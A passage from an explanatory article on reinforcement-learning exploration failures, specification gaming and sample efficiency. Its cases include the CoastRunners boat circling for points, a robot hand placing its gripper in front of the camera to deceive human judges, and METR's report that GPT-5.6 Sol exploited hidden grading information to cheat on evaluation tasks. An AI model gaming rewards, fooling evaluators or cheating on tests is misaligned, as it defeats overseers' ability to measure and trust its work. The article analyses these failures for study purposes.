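To control the arm, FIND uses π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The team first trained the model on 50 demonstrations of each task. FIND then kept the model fixed and learned corrections to its actions, much as Res-HIL does, but without a person taking over the controls. It applies a correction only if it predicts a better result than the original action would give. Over five runs, the average success rate, as assessed by human judges, rose from 55% to 71.9%. When the team removed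 either the task selection or the check on corrections, the robot improved much less.

In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and a person had to step in 30 times, once every 12 minutes on average. The robot had dropped an object in an awkward position in 21 of these cases, couldn't separate objects in seven, and couldn't reach an object in two. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. A person could do other work nearby, but couldn't leave the robot to practise overnight.

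FIND also depends on tasks that undo one another. A robot can close a drawer and then practise opening it, but it can't undo squeezing an orange, so someone still has to supply a new one.

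## Hide-and-seek, mazes and a simulated runner: poor solutions found first

Robots that start from demonstrations have already seen a successful attempt. An agent that starts with random actions can learn only from the rewards it happens to find, and it usually finds the easy ones first. It then repeats the actions that earned them, which leaves fewer attempts for finding anything better.

### One point now or a hundred later

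Suppose an agent makes up to five moves per attempt, choosing from four actions at each move. One of the four actions, if taken first, ends the attempt and gives a reward of 1. One sequence of five moves, which starts with a different action, gives a reward of 100. All other sequences give 0.

An agent that moves at random stops at once in a quarter of its attempts, for an average reward of 0.25 per attempt. It completes the long sequence once in 4⁵, or 1,024, attempts, which adds only about 0.1 to that average. Most of its reward therefore comes from stopping, even though the reward for completing the sequence is a hundred times larger.

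Learning depends on how the opening actions compare in average reward. Stopping earns 1 point, while the correct first move followed by four random ones earns an average of 100/4⁴, or 0.39. A policy-gradient method therefore makes stopping more probable, even when it uses the exact averages. Estimates from real batches usually favour stopping even more, because in a batch of 100 attempts, about 25 stop immediately and score a point, and 91% of such batches don't contain the long sequence at all.

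The better result gets rarer as the agent stops more often. The table covers the case where the other three opening actions stay equally likely and later moves stay random.

| Chance of stopping at once | The long sequence occurs once in |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1,024 attempts |
| 90% | 7,680 attempts |
| 99% | 76,800 attempts |
| 99.9% | 768,000 attempts |

Always stopping is a local optimum, because an agent that occasionally tries the long route gives up 1 point for an average of at most 0.39. If the agent chose correctly at each of the last four moves with probability q, the long route would be worth 100q⁴ points on average, which is more than 1 once q passes 0.32. Random play already gives a q of 0.25, so the agent needs to improve only a little, but it practises those moves only when it doesn't stop.

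A lucky early success can also lead the agent to favour the long route, because it earns 100 points, four times the total from the 25 stops in the same batch. Two runs of the same program with different random numbers can therefore end up with very different policies.

Researchers measure how varied a policy's choices are by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each action. Four equally likely actions give 2 bits. If the agent stops 97% of the time and takes each of the other three actions 1% of the time, the entropy is 0.24 bits, and the agent hardly explores. Language-model agents can narrow their choices without changes to their weights, as those in *Learn2Play Bench* did when they settled on a plan too early.

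### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

Some agents do move on from their first solution. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. Each team had one to three players, who could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

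Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. After that, the hiders received a reward of 1 at every step when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Neither side received a reward for touching a box or a ramp. The agents learned with PPO, playing against copies of themselves.

| New strategy | Games played so far |
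|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build a fort from boxes and lock it | About 25 million |
| Seekers use a ramp to jump into the fort | About 100 million |
| Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | About 110 million |
| Seekers ride on top of a box to the fort | About 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | After 380 million |

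The agents learned the simple strategies first. Running away starts to help after a few lucky moves, but a fort is useful only once several boxes are in the right places. The team's measurements of training speed put the figure for locking the ramps slightly higher, at 132.3 million games, which took 34 hours. Baker and colleagues didn't test people, but if each game took a person one minute, 380 million games would take about 720 years without a break.

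The team had thought that locking the ramps would be the last strategy. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted the chasing and the forts but were surprised when seekers rode on boxes. A seeker uses a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then grabs the box and pushes, and the two move together. This works because agents can push themselves along even when they aren't touching the floor. Some hiders also avoided the contest by running out of the arena with boxes as shields. The final version of the game deducts 10 points from players who go too far outside.

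In one variant, the hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food. While the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

### How an opponent can dislodge a habit

In the five-move example, stopping always earns a reward of 1, so the agent never has a reason to do anything else. If an opponent learned to block that reward, stopping would be worth 0, and the correct opening move, still worth 0.39, would become the best choice. The full sequence would be just as hard to find by chance, but learning would no longer push the agent away from it.

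The hiders' forts were a good solution until the seekers used ramps to get in, and a much worse one afterwards. Because each side plays against copies trained for equally long, it also tends to face opponents it can sometimes beat. Against a far stronger opponent, nearly every attempt would fail, so the agent would learn little about which moves are better.

The number of strategies the agents learned depended heavily on how much the arena changed between games. All six appeared when walls, object positions and team sizes varied at random. Only four appeared without walls, and only two in one-against-one games without walls, where hiders in some versions carried a box as a shield. Training also needed large batches of experience. OpenAI reports that agents trained with the two smallest batch sizes it tried never reached the ramp-locking stage in the number of games allowed.

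Competition pushes agents to abandon a strategy only if their opponents can beat it. In another variant, food appeared at changing places within a central square, and hiders could eat it only while hidden. The best plan was to build a fort around the whole square. The hiders learned this plan after 15 billion samples of experience when the square's sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, and after 45 billion when they were a fifth as long. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders settled for a small fort and ignored the food. The small fort still kept them hidden, so they had little reason to change.

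### The runner on its back

A simulated runner has no opponent to make it change its behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a failed training run with HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot that can move only forwards or backwards in a vertical plane. The agent was rewarded for the robot's forward speed, and it learned to flip the robot over and push it along on its back.

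Irpan's guess at how this happened resembles the five-move example, with more steps. While moving at random, the agent earned more reward for falling forward than for standing still, so it learned to fall. From there, one strong push produced a backflip and a little more reward, so it learned to backflip. Once it landed on its back every time, learning to wriggle forward was easier than learning to get up and run. Each change improved on the one before, but to run properly, the agent would first have had to give up reward it was already getting.

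He describes a similar failure with Reacher, a two-part arm that has to touch a target. The network's random starting weights tended to produce extreme forces, so the arm spun very fast. Slowing down took several well-chosen actions in a row, and the agent never learned to do it in that run.

Irpan's explanation is plausible, but he didn't test it, and these two runs were picked because they failed. *Benchmarking Recent Progress in Deep RL for Continuous Control* (2017) suggests that the problem is common, since it says simulated walking and running tasks have quite a few local optima. In Irpan's experience, such failures are much more common than ones in which an agent exploits a faulty objective. The runner's objective was sound, since running well would have earned more reward.

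### A maze where getting closer leads to a dead end

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, built a maze to make this problem easy to see. A simulated robot starts at one end and has a fixed time to reach the goal. It has six distance sensors and a crude compass that shows the direction of the goal. Several dead ends lead towards the goal, while the real route leads away from it at first.

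The robots learned by artificial evolution instead of reinforcement learning. A program called NEAT kept a population of 250 small neural networks, let each one steer the robot, and made altered copies of those with the best scores. In the goal-directed version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. A robot that finished in a dead end near the goal therefore outscored one that had covered half of the real route, and the population filled with descendants of the network that had steered into the dead end.

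The alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal. It scores a robot by how far its final position x lies from the k nearest positions where other robots have finished:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are those positions, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier robots. The first robot to reach a dead end scores well, but later ones don't because others have already finished there, so the search moves on. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to decide when to stop.

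| Maze | Goal-directed search | Novelty search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not given |

On the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting closer to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. Novelty search needed about 35,000 attempts on average when it succeeded. On the medium maze, where the dead ends were less misleading, both methods always worked, but rewarding closeness to the goal took three times as many attempts as novelty search.

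The last row shows that novelty search depends on the maze being enclosed. With two outer walls gone, a robot could finish somewhere new by wandering off into open space, and the method almost always failed. It also relied on its designers' decision to compare robots by their final positions. That is a sensible choice for a maze, but in a less familiar task nobody may know what to compare. The goal-directed search might have done well too if its score had measured distance along the corridors instead of in a straight line, but that would require a map of the maze.

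### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to keep taking more random actions. With ε = 0.1, an epsilon-greedy agent that has learned to stop for 1 point takes the correct opening move 2.5% of the time and completes the long sequence about once in 10,240 attempts. With ε = 0.5, it completes the sequence once in 2,048 attempts. But even after learning the sequence, it would complete only about 10% of its attempts at ε = 0.5, compared with 68% at ε = 0.1. Programs often start with a high ε and lower it, which works only if the agent finds the better behaviour before ε becomes too low.

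Policy-gradient methods often add a bonus for entropy, so that the agent gives up some reward to keep its choices varied. For the opening move, the best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to

exp(action's value / β)

where β is the weight of the bonus. With β = 1 and random later moves, the agent stops only 44% of the time and still finds the long sequence about once in 1,070 attempts. With β = 0.1, the figure is about once in 114,000. A weight that works for one task may be useless in another where the rewards are ten times larger, so someone has to tune it.

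Novelty bonuses helped in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, but researchers must choose what counts as new. Baker and colleagues tried one in their arena without the hide-and-seek reward. The agent moved the boxes a lot when only their positions counted, but much less when their rotation and speed counted too, because there were then far more ways to reach a new state. Irpan wrote in 2018 that he knew of no exploration method that worked consistently in every environment.

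A search that fails may succeed if it is restarted from scratch. Goal-directed search solved the hard maze in 3 of 40 runs, or 7.5%, so about 30 separate runs would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Each run could use 250,000 attempts, so the total could reach 7.5 million, over 200 times what novelty search needed on average. Restarts are easy in simulation, where the runs can happen at the same time, but a physical robot would have to repeat all its practice.

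A curriculum removes most of the search by starting with easier versions of the task. If the five-move agent begins one move from the end, it finds the correct move in about four attempts. Its starting point can then be moved back one move at a time, for a total of about 20 attempts instead of 1,024. This is the backward method from Montezuma's Revenge, and it works only if someone knows the route and can place the agent partway along it. Lehman and Stanley object that for ambitious goals, the useful intermediate steps may be impossible to identify in advance.

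Demonstrations also show the agent the route, and the agent doesn't have to copy them well. If it gets each of the last four moves right a third of the time, the long sequence is worth 1.23 on average, more than stopping. But someone must already be able to do the task, and recording demonstrations takes time, as the robot-arm projects showed. The agent may also copy the demonstrator's poor habits, such as the slow movements people make when operating a robot by remote control.

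A population of agents can keep several behaviours going at once, so that one early success doesn't crowd out the rest, but researchers have to run and train all the agents. Lehman and Stanley warn that methods for keeping a population diverse can still fail if local optima are everywhere. Competition can also fail. Opponents may settle into a stalemate at a mediocre level of play or cycle through the same strategies, and sometimes one side gets so far ahead that the other can't learn from losing. The hide-and-seek agents avoided these outcomes for six strategies, but even the first four took 31.7 billion steps.

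### People get stuck too

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) is about learning traps, which are false beliefs that persist despite extensive experience. In the experiments, people decided whether to approach cartoon bees. Approaching a friendly bee earned them points and approaching a dangerous one lost them points, but they found out which kind a bee was only if they approached it. A bee was dangerous only if it had two particular features, such as two legs and single wings.

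Someone who loses points to such a bee may decide that all two-legged bees are dangerous, avoid them, and never discover that two-legged bees with other wings are friendly. If all four combinations of legs and wings are equally common, this person misses a third of the friendly bees. But every bee they do approach is friendly, so they have no reason to suspect a mistake. Rich and Gureckis attribute this trap to selective attention. Paying attention to one feature usually makes learning easier, but here it keeps people from discovering the exception. People fell into the trap even when the researchers changed the task in ways that should have helped them avoid it.

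The agent in the five-move example rarely sees the better result because it is hard to produce by chance. The bee-watcher could see a better result at any time by approaching one more two-legged bee, but expects to lose points by doing so.

Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that learning a method that works can keep people from seeing a simpler one. He asked them to measure out an amount of water using three jars of different sizes. *Mind the Trap*, a later study of mindfulness and rigid thinking, uses problems adapted from his. In one, the jars hold 31, 61 and 12 units and the target is 6. The solution is to fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice (61 − 31 − 12 − 12 = 6). After several problems with the same solution, participants get one with jars of 18, 48 and 4 and a target of 22. The old method still works (48 − 18 − 4 − 4), but 18 + 4 is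 simpler.

People who had practised the long method tended to keep using it, while those who hadn't saw the short one immediately, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). The language models in *Reason to Play* similarly replayed their first winning route with all its detours. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* tested this kind of fixation on a different task and concluded that people could see an alternative strategy but were often unwilling to explore it.

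When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half of them found the short solution, although the warning didn't say what it was. Other attempts to prevent or weaken the habit of using the long method had mostly failed, according to a later paper that Psychology Software Tools quotes. It did help to give people a problem that only the short method could solve. For example, with jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6, the long method gives 9, while 14 − 8 gives the right answer. After such a problem, people tended to use the short method on later problems where either would work, although some kept using the long one even when it gave the wrong answer.

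## The boat race and the false grasp: high scores that miss the goal

The runner on its back missed a behaviour that would have earned it more reward. Other agents find the behaviour that earns the most reward, but it isn't what the designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is named after this problem, in which an agent meets the objective as written but not as intended. People do it too, for example when a student rewarded for good homework copies a classmate's answers.

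### A boat that never finishes

The best-known case comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), its researchers used this score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well an agent raced.

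The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat hits them. It drove in a large circle, timing its turns to hit each target just as it reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire, went the wrong way on the track and didn't finish the race. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players. The human players were probably trying to win the race, so the margin doesn't show that the agent would beat people playing for points.

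An example with invented numbers shows why circling can score more than finishing the course. Suppose a run lasts 100 seconds, just long enough to complete a course with 40 targets worth one point each. The boat reaches the lagoon after 10 seconds, hitting three targets on the way, and then hits three more in each 6-second circle. If it circles until time runs out, it scores 48 points, compared with at most 40 for completing the course.

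finishing the race = 40 points

circling = 3 + (90 / 6) × 3 = 48 points

If the agent circles in a fraction p of its runs and finishes the race in the others, its average score is 40 + 8p. The average rises with p, so training that raises it makes circling more common. In the five-move example from the previous section, a little practice on the long route made that route worth more than stopping. Here, practice at racing can't make racing worth more than circling, because even a perfect racer gets only 40 points.

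A less skilful agent might behave better. If it mistimed its turns and hit only two targets per circle, circling would earn 33 points, and it would score more by racing, provided it could still hit the targets on the course. Circling scores more than racing only if the agent hits more than about 2.5 targets per circle. An agent could race properly for a while, then switch to circling as its steering improved. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so mistakes in the reward matter more as algorithms improve.

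A bonus for finishing might fix the problem if it is large enough. Ten extra points would put racing ahead, 50 to 48. But if runs could last 200 seconds, circling would earn 96 points, while racing would still earn 50 because the run ends at the finish line. The bonus would then have to be more than 56 points, and the agent would still have to finish at least once to discover it.

### Wrong objective or unfinished search?

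The circling boat and the runner on its back look similar because each repeats an odd behaviour and has stopped getting better at what its designers wanted. More exploration or a fresh start might get the runner onto its feet, but would only help the boat start circling in its lagoon sooner.

One way to tell the two problems apart is to have a person or a simple hand-written controller perform the task as intended, then score the result with the agent's own reward function. If this scores higher than the learned behaviour, the agent's search is at fault, and if it scores lower, the reward is. The runner would have scored higher by running properly, so its search was at fault. OpenAI reports that the boat scored higher by circling than it could have by completing the course normally, so its reward was at fault.

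A clumsy demonstration can make this test misleading. If a person slowly operating a robot arm by remote control earns less reward than the robot does with its strange shortcut, a faster performance of the same task might still earn more than the shortcut. The comparison also has to use the return that the agent maximises, with the same discount factor and time limit.

A second check is to start a new training run from the intended behaviour. If the agent keeps that behaviour and improves on it, the original problem was probably that the agent hadn't found it. If the agent drifts back to the shortcut while its return rises, the shortcut does yield more reward. Someone has to watch the agent and notice something odd before either check can begin, because the score alone wouldn't show the problem.

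### A bicycle that rides in circles

Reward shaping, which adds small rewards on the way to a distant goal, can create loopholes of its own. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. When they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, it rode in a loop, earning reward each time it headed towards the goal.

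The arithmetic is similar to the boat's. Suppose the agent earns one point for every metre of progress and rides in a circle 20 metres across. Each lap is about 63 metres long and earns 20 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points and ends the attempt. Circling earns as much after 50 laps, or about 3.1 kilometres, and each further lap adds another 20 points.

Circling is therefore the best policy under this reward when there is no time limit and no discounting. If each attempt ended after two kilometres, circling would earn at most 640 points and riding straight would score more. An agent that still circled would instead have a search problem, because it would have failed to find the best policy, even though the bicycle and the reward were the same.

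Cook writes in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* that a reinforcement learning approach, apparently this one, used 1,700 practice rides and that the agent still couldn't ride in a straight line. He finds it mysterious that people learn without that much practice and without analyzing the bicycle's equations of motion.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. The designer gives every situation s a number, its potential Φ(s), which is higher for situations that seem more promising. The extra reward for moving from s to the next situation s′ is then

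F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Without discounting (γ = 1), a metre of progress earns one point and a metre in the wrong direction costs one. A lap of the circle earns 20 points and loses 20.

The same thing happens on any loop. If the bicycle goes from A to B to C and back to A, the extra rewards are

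[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

In a loop of any length, every potential is added once and subtracted once, so the extra rewards add up to zero. A ride that reaches the goal collects 1,000 extra points in total, whether its route is straight or winding. The extra rewards show the agent at each step whether it is getting closer to the goal, but it can't earn more of them by taking a detour.

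With discounting, the potentials in the middle still cancel. Over n steps from the starting situation s₀, the extra rewards add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the ride never ends, the first term shrinks to zero. If the ride does end, the designer makes the first term zero by setting the potential of every final situation to zero. Either way, the extra rewards total −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. They change every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy without them is also the best with them. A single lap may now leave a small gain or loss, but the rest of the ride cancels it.

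Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, an extra reward without this form may make a worse policy the best one. They trace some well-known shaping failures to such rewards. A designer can often spot such a reward by looking for a loop with a positive total, such as the boat's circle, which earns three points each time.

The guarantee preserves the policy that the original reward favours, even if that policy misses the designer's goal. It doesn't ensure that the agent will find that policy. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with the potentials as its value estimates. In effect, the designer gives the agent a first guess about which situations are good. A helpful guess should speed up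 learning, but the agent has to unlearn a poor one.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of humanoid running, notes that most successful robot learning uses simpler shaping rewards that can change the best policy. This change is probably sometimes intentional. For example, Seo and colleagues penalised jerky movements because they wanted a smooth gait as well as a fast one, and a reward that left the best policy unchanged couldn't have made smoothness part of the goal.

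### The brick turned over

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes several reward-shaping problems on one task, in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When only a finished stack earned reward, the agent learned nothing. The team therefore added smaller rewards for partial progress. At every step, the agent got 0.125 if its fingers were around the brick's position, 0.25 if the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 if the bricks were stacked.

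The program gave the grasping reward when the brick was high enough that the arm should have been holding it. But in one version of the program, the agent collected the reward by flipping the brick over. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the program measured the height of the brick's bottom face. Flipping the brick put that face on top, so the measured height rose while the brick stayed on the table.

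Whether more search would have helped depends on the rest of the reward. If only grasping earned reward, a flipped brick earned as much as a lifted one, and the agent had nothing better to find. If stacking earned 1 per step, as in the final version, it would have beaten flipping, which earned 0.25. Flipping would then have been a local optimum that the faulty measurement created.

Another of the team's failures was clearly a search problem. The agent held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Suppose 60 steps remain. Holding the brick earns 60 × 0.25 = 15. If the agent instead releases the brick and stacks it successfully, it earns nothing for five steps and then 1 per step for the remaining 55, for a total of 55. If a failed attempt earns nothing, stacking earns more on average only if it succeeds more than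 27% of the time (15/55). An agent that succeeds less often earns more by holding on, so it never gets the practice it needs.

Popov and colleagues found these faults while designing the reward, and their final policy stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. They also got the simplest reward, 1 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise, to work by starting attempts at random points along the path of an agent that could already do the task. Learning took about a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots, not counting the first agent's training. Rewarding only the finished stack leaves fewer measurements to get wrong, but agents need this kind of help to learn from it.

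### A grasp that fooled the judges

Some behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had a neural network learn the reward from people's judgements instead. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The network, or reward model, predicts a reward for every step, and training adjusts it to agree with the person's choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, then

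probability that the person prefers clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 3 and 1, for example, the model predicts an 88% chance that the person will choose the first clip. If they choose the second, training raises R₂ and lowers R₁. Meanwhile, the agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies more clips.

Learning from human comparisons saves people time. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, which produced a less elegant flip.

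The same post describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead fooled the people judging it. The robot placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. A real grasp and a false one looked alike from that angle, so the reward model had no basis for scoring them differently, and the false one was presumably easier to learn.

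More comparisons from the same camera would probably have repeated the mistake. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, but these judges were wrong in the same direction each time. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made it easier to judge depth.

In Pong, the failure came from the reward model, which had learned only part of what makes good play. Christiano and colleagues trained it only on comparisons from the beginning of training, when the agent still played badly. The resulting agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and they kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. More feedback does help here if people keep judging the agent's latest behaviour, because they can mark down a trick soon after the agent finds it.

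Newer robot systems use pretrained models for much of the judging, which raises the same risk. The AI judge of Fang and colleagues matched human judges perfectly in a test. That is good evidence that the judge is accurate on similar attempts, but weaker evidence that it is accurate on a policy trained for hours on its verdicts, because training favours any attempt that the judge wrongly accepts. Using people to assess the final success rates, as the team did, is therefore a sensible precaution.

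### Why lists of examples don't show how common this is

Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming by April 2020. In some, the agent exploits errors in a simulator. For example, a simulated robot learning to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. This trick would fail on a real robot, but physical hardware has loopholes too. In one experiment with artificial evolution, a circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own oscillation. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is an assumption the designer didn't notice making, and people make such assumptions about the real world too.

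The list shows how varied the failures are, but not how often they happen. People contribute cases because they are surprising or funny, so the list leaves out rewards that worked as intended. Its sixty examples could come from a few hundred training runs or from millions. Irpan's impression, mentioned in the previous section, was that agents get stuck in local optima much more often than they exploit a faulty objective. But that is one researcher's experience up to 2018, and the proportions may have changed as agents have become better at searching.

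An unexpected solution can also be what the designers wanted. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, surprised human experts with a pivotal 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Its objective was to win, which was also what its designers wanted, so the strangeness of the move was not a problem. Krakovna and colleagues put this move and the flipped brick at opposite ends of a spectrum and say there is no objective way to divide it. They add that a loophole may not matter to someone who uses Atari games only to test how well an algorithm maximises a score.

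### When cheating changes the measurement

Loopholes also affect tests of finished systems, including tests of how long a task an agent can handle. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

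METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On some tasks, Sol obtained hidden information about how METR would check its work or what the expected answer was. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. The estimate of Sol's ability depends heavily on how the cheating attempts are counted.

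| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same behaviour by the model. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the work, but counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

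Iavorskaia and colleagues faced a similar question in their tests with the vent lid, but they had a clear rule and could see which attempts broke it. METR can count only the cheating it detects, and it believes the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

The case also differs from the boat race because Sol was not learning from its score during the test. It may have picked up the habit in training, but METR's results don't show how. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. Based on the general trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, METR judges that Sol is not significantly ahead of the other leading models on software and research tasks.

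## Why people need fewer attempts: the rival explanations

Most agents that learned Atari and the VGDL grid games from scratch needed far more practice than people did. Two essays from 2026 explain this in nearly opposite ways. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than today's models, and concludes that making the models bigger won't close the gap. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes most of the gap to unequal comparisons. Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose views the LessWrong essay criticises, replied in the comments. He thinks the brain uses a better kind of learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. Much of the evidence on all sides comes from language models, because their training data is easier to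 count than a robot's experience.

### What each side counts

Patel first compares how many words people and language models learn from. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million by adulthood. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens gets 100,000 times as much language as the person, and one trained on 200 trillion gets a million times as much.

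The LessWrong essay counts what reaches a child's eyes. An optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying roughly 10 bits a second, and the second eye adds perhaps 20% because it sees nearly the same scene. By the age of 12, a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds:

1,000,000 × 10 × 1.2 × 200,000,000 = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

A training corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits per token, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits.

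| What one counts | Person | Language model | Who has had more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words (Patel) | 200 million by adulthood | 20 to 200 trillion | The model, by 100,000 to 1 million times |
| All sensory input, converted to tokens (Patel) | About 20 to 200 billion by adulthood | 20 to 200 trillion | The model, by about 100 to 10,000 times |
| Bits (LessWrong essay) | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ from the eyes by age 12 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ of text | The child, by 15 times |

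The last row makes the model look better than it should, because the estimate doesn't fully correct for repetition in what a child sees. A child who looks at the same wall for a minute learns almost nothing after the first second. Byrnes adds that a fair count would include the images that leading models train on.

Patel and Byrnes both point out that people who are blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else, so visual data can't explain why people learn quickly. The strength of this reply depends on how much data the other senses supply. Byrnes thinks vision supplies over 99% of sensory data, though he says he didn't double-check. If so, a blind child would have received less than a sixth as many bits as the text corpus contains. The guess in the LessWrong essay is that the other senses together carry about as much data as vision, in which case a blind child would still have received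 15 times as much as the corpus contains.

### Earlier experience and the driving lesson

The LessWrong essay's main explanation is that adults bring years of earlier learning to every new task. Hiding the visual clues in the ladder-and-key game made people eleven times slower, which supports this explanation but leaves most of the gap between people and learning agents unexplained.

Both sides usually use driving as their example. A teenager learns in about 20 hours according to Patel, or 30 according to the LessWrong essay. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 20 hours of practice covers 600 miles. According to the LessWrong essay, Waymo's driverless cars have driven about 200 million miles, and Tesla owners have driven 10 billion using Tesla's supervised self-driving software. These distances are about 330,000 and 17 million times the teenager's, respectively.

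Patel says that even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience, the companies have still needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Driving Tesla's miles at 30 miles an hour would take 333 million hours, or 3,600 times the teenager's waking hours, which fits Patel's claim. Driving Waymo's would take 6.7 million hours, only about 71 times the teenager's, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

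But these totals don't show how many miles a self-driving car needs to learn to drive. Waymo's software drove those 200 million miles itself, so it could already drive before it covered most of them. Companies also don't necessarily train on every mile their cars cover, and a driverless taxi service has to meet a higher standard than someone who has just passed a driving test.

Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with a fleet's mileage is unfair, but argues that nobody has a general learning program that could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he reasons, someone would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

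The LessWrong author replied that there was a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the planning agent from the Atari tests, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times the 30 hours of lessons but less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life. Nobody has tested the claim, because the model would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer. The author also conceded that some algorithmic ideas are still missing. Byrnes's argument is good evidence that no such program is available today, but it doesn't show whether the obstacle is the algorithm or the size of the computer.

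Earlier experience explains less about AlphaStar, a program that reached Grandmaster, the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. It then played against versions of itself for 44 days. The paper on AlphaStar doesn't say how much play this was, so the LessWrong author estimated it from the training speed:

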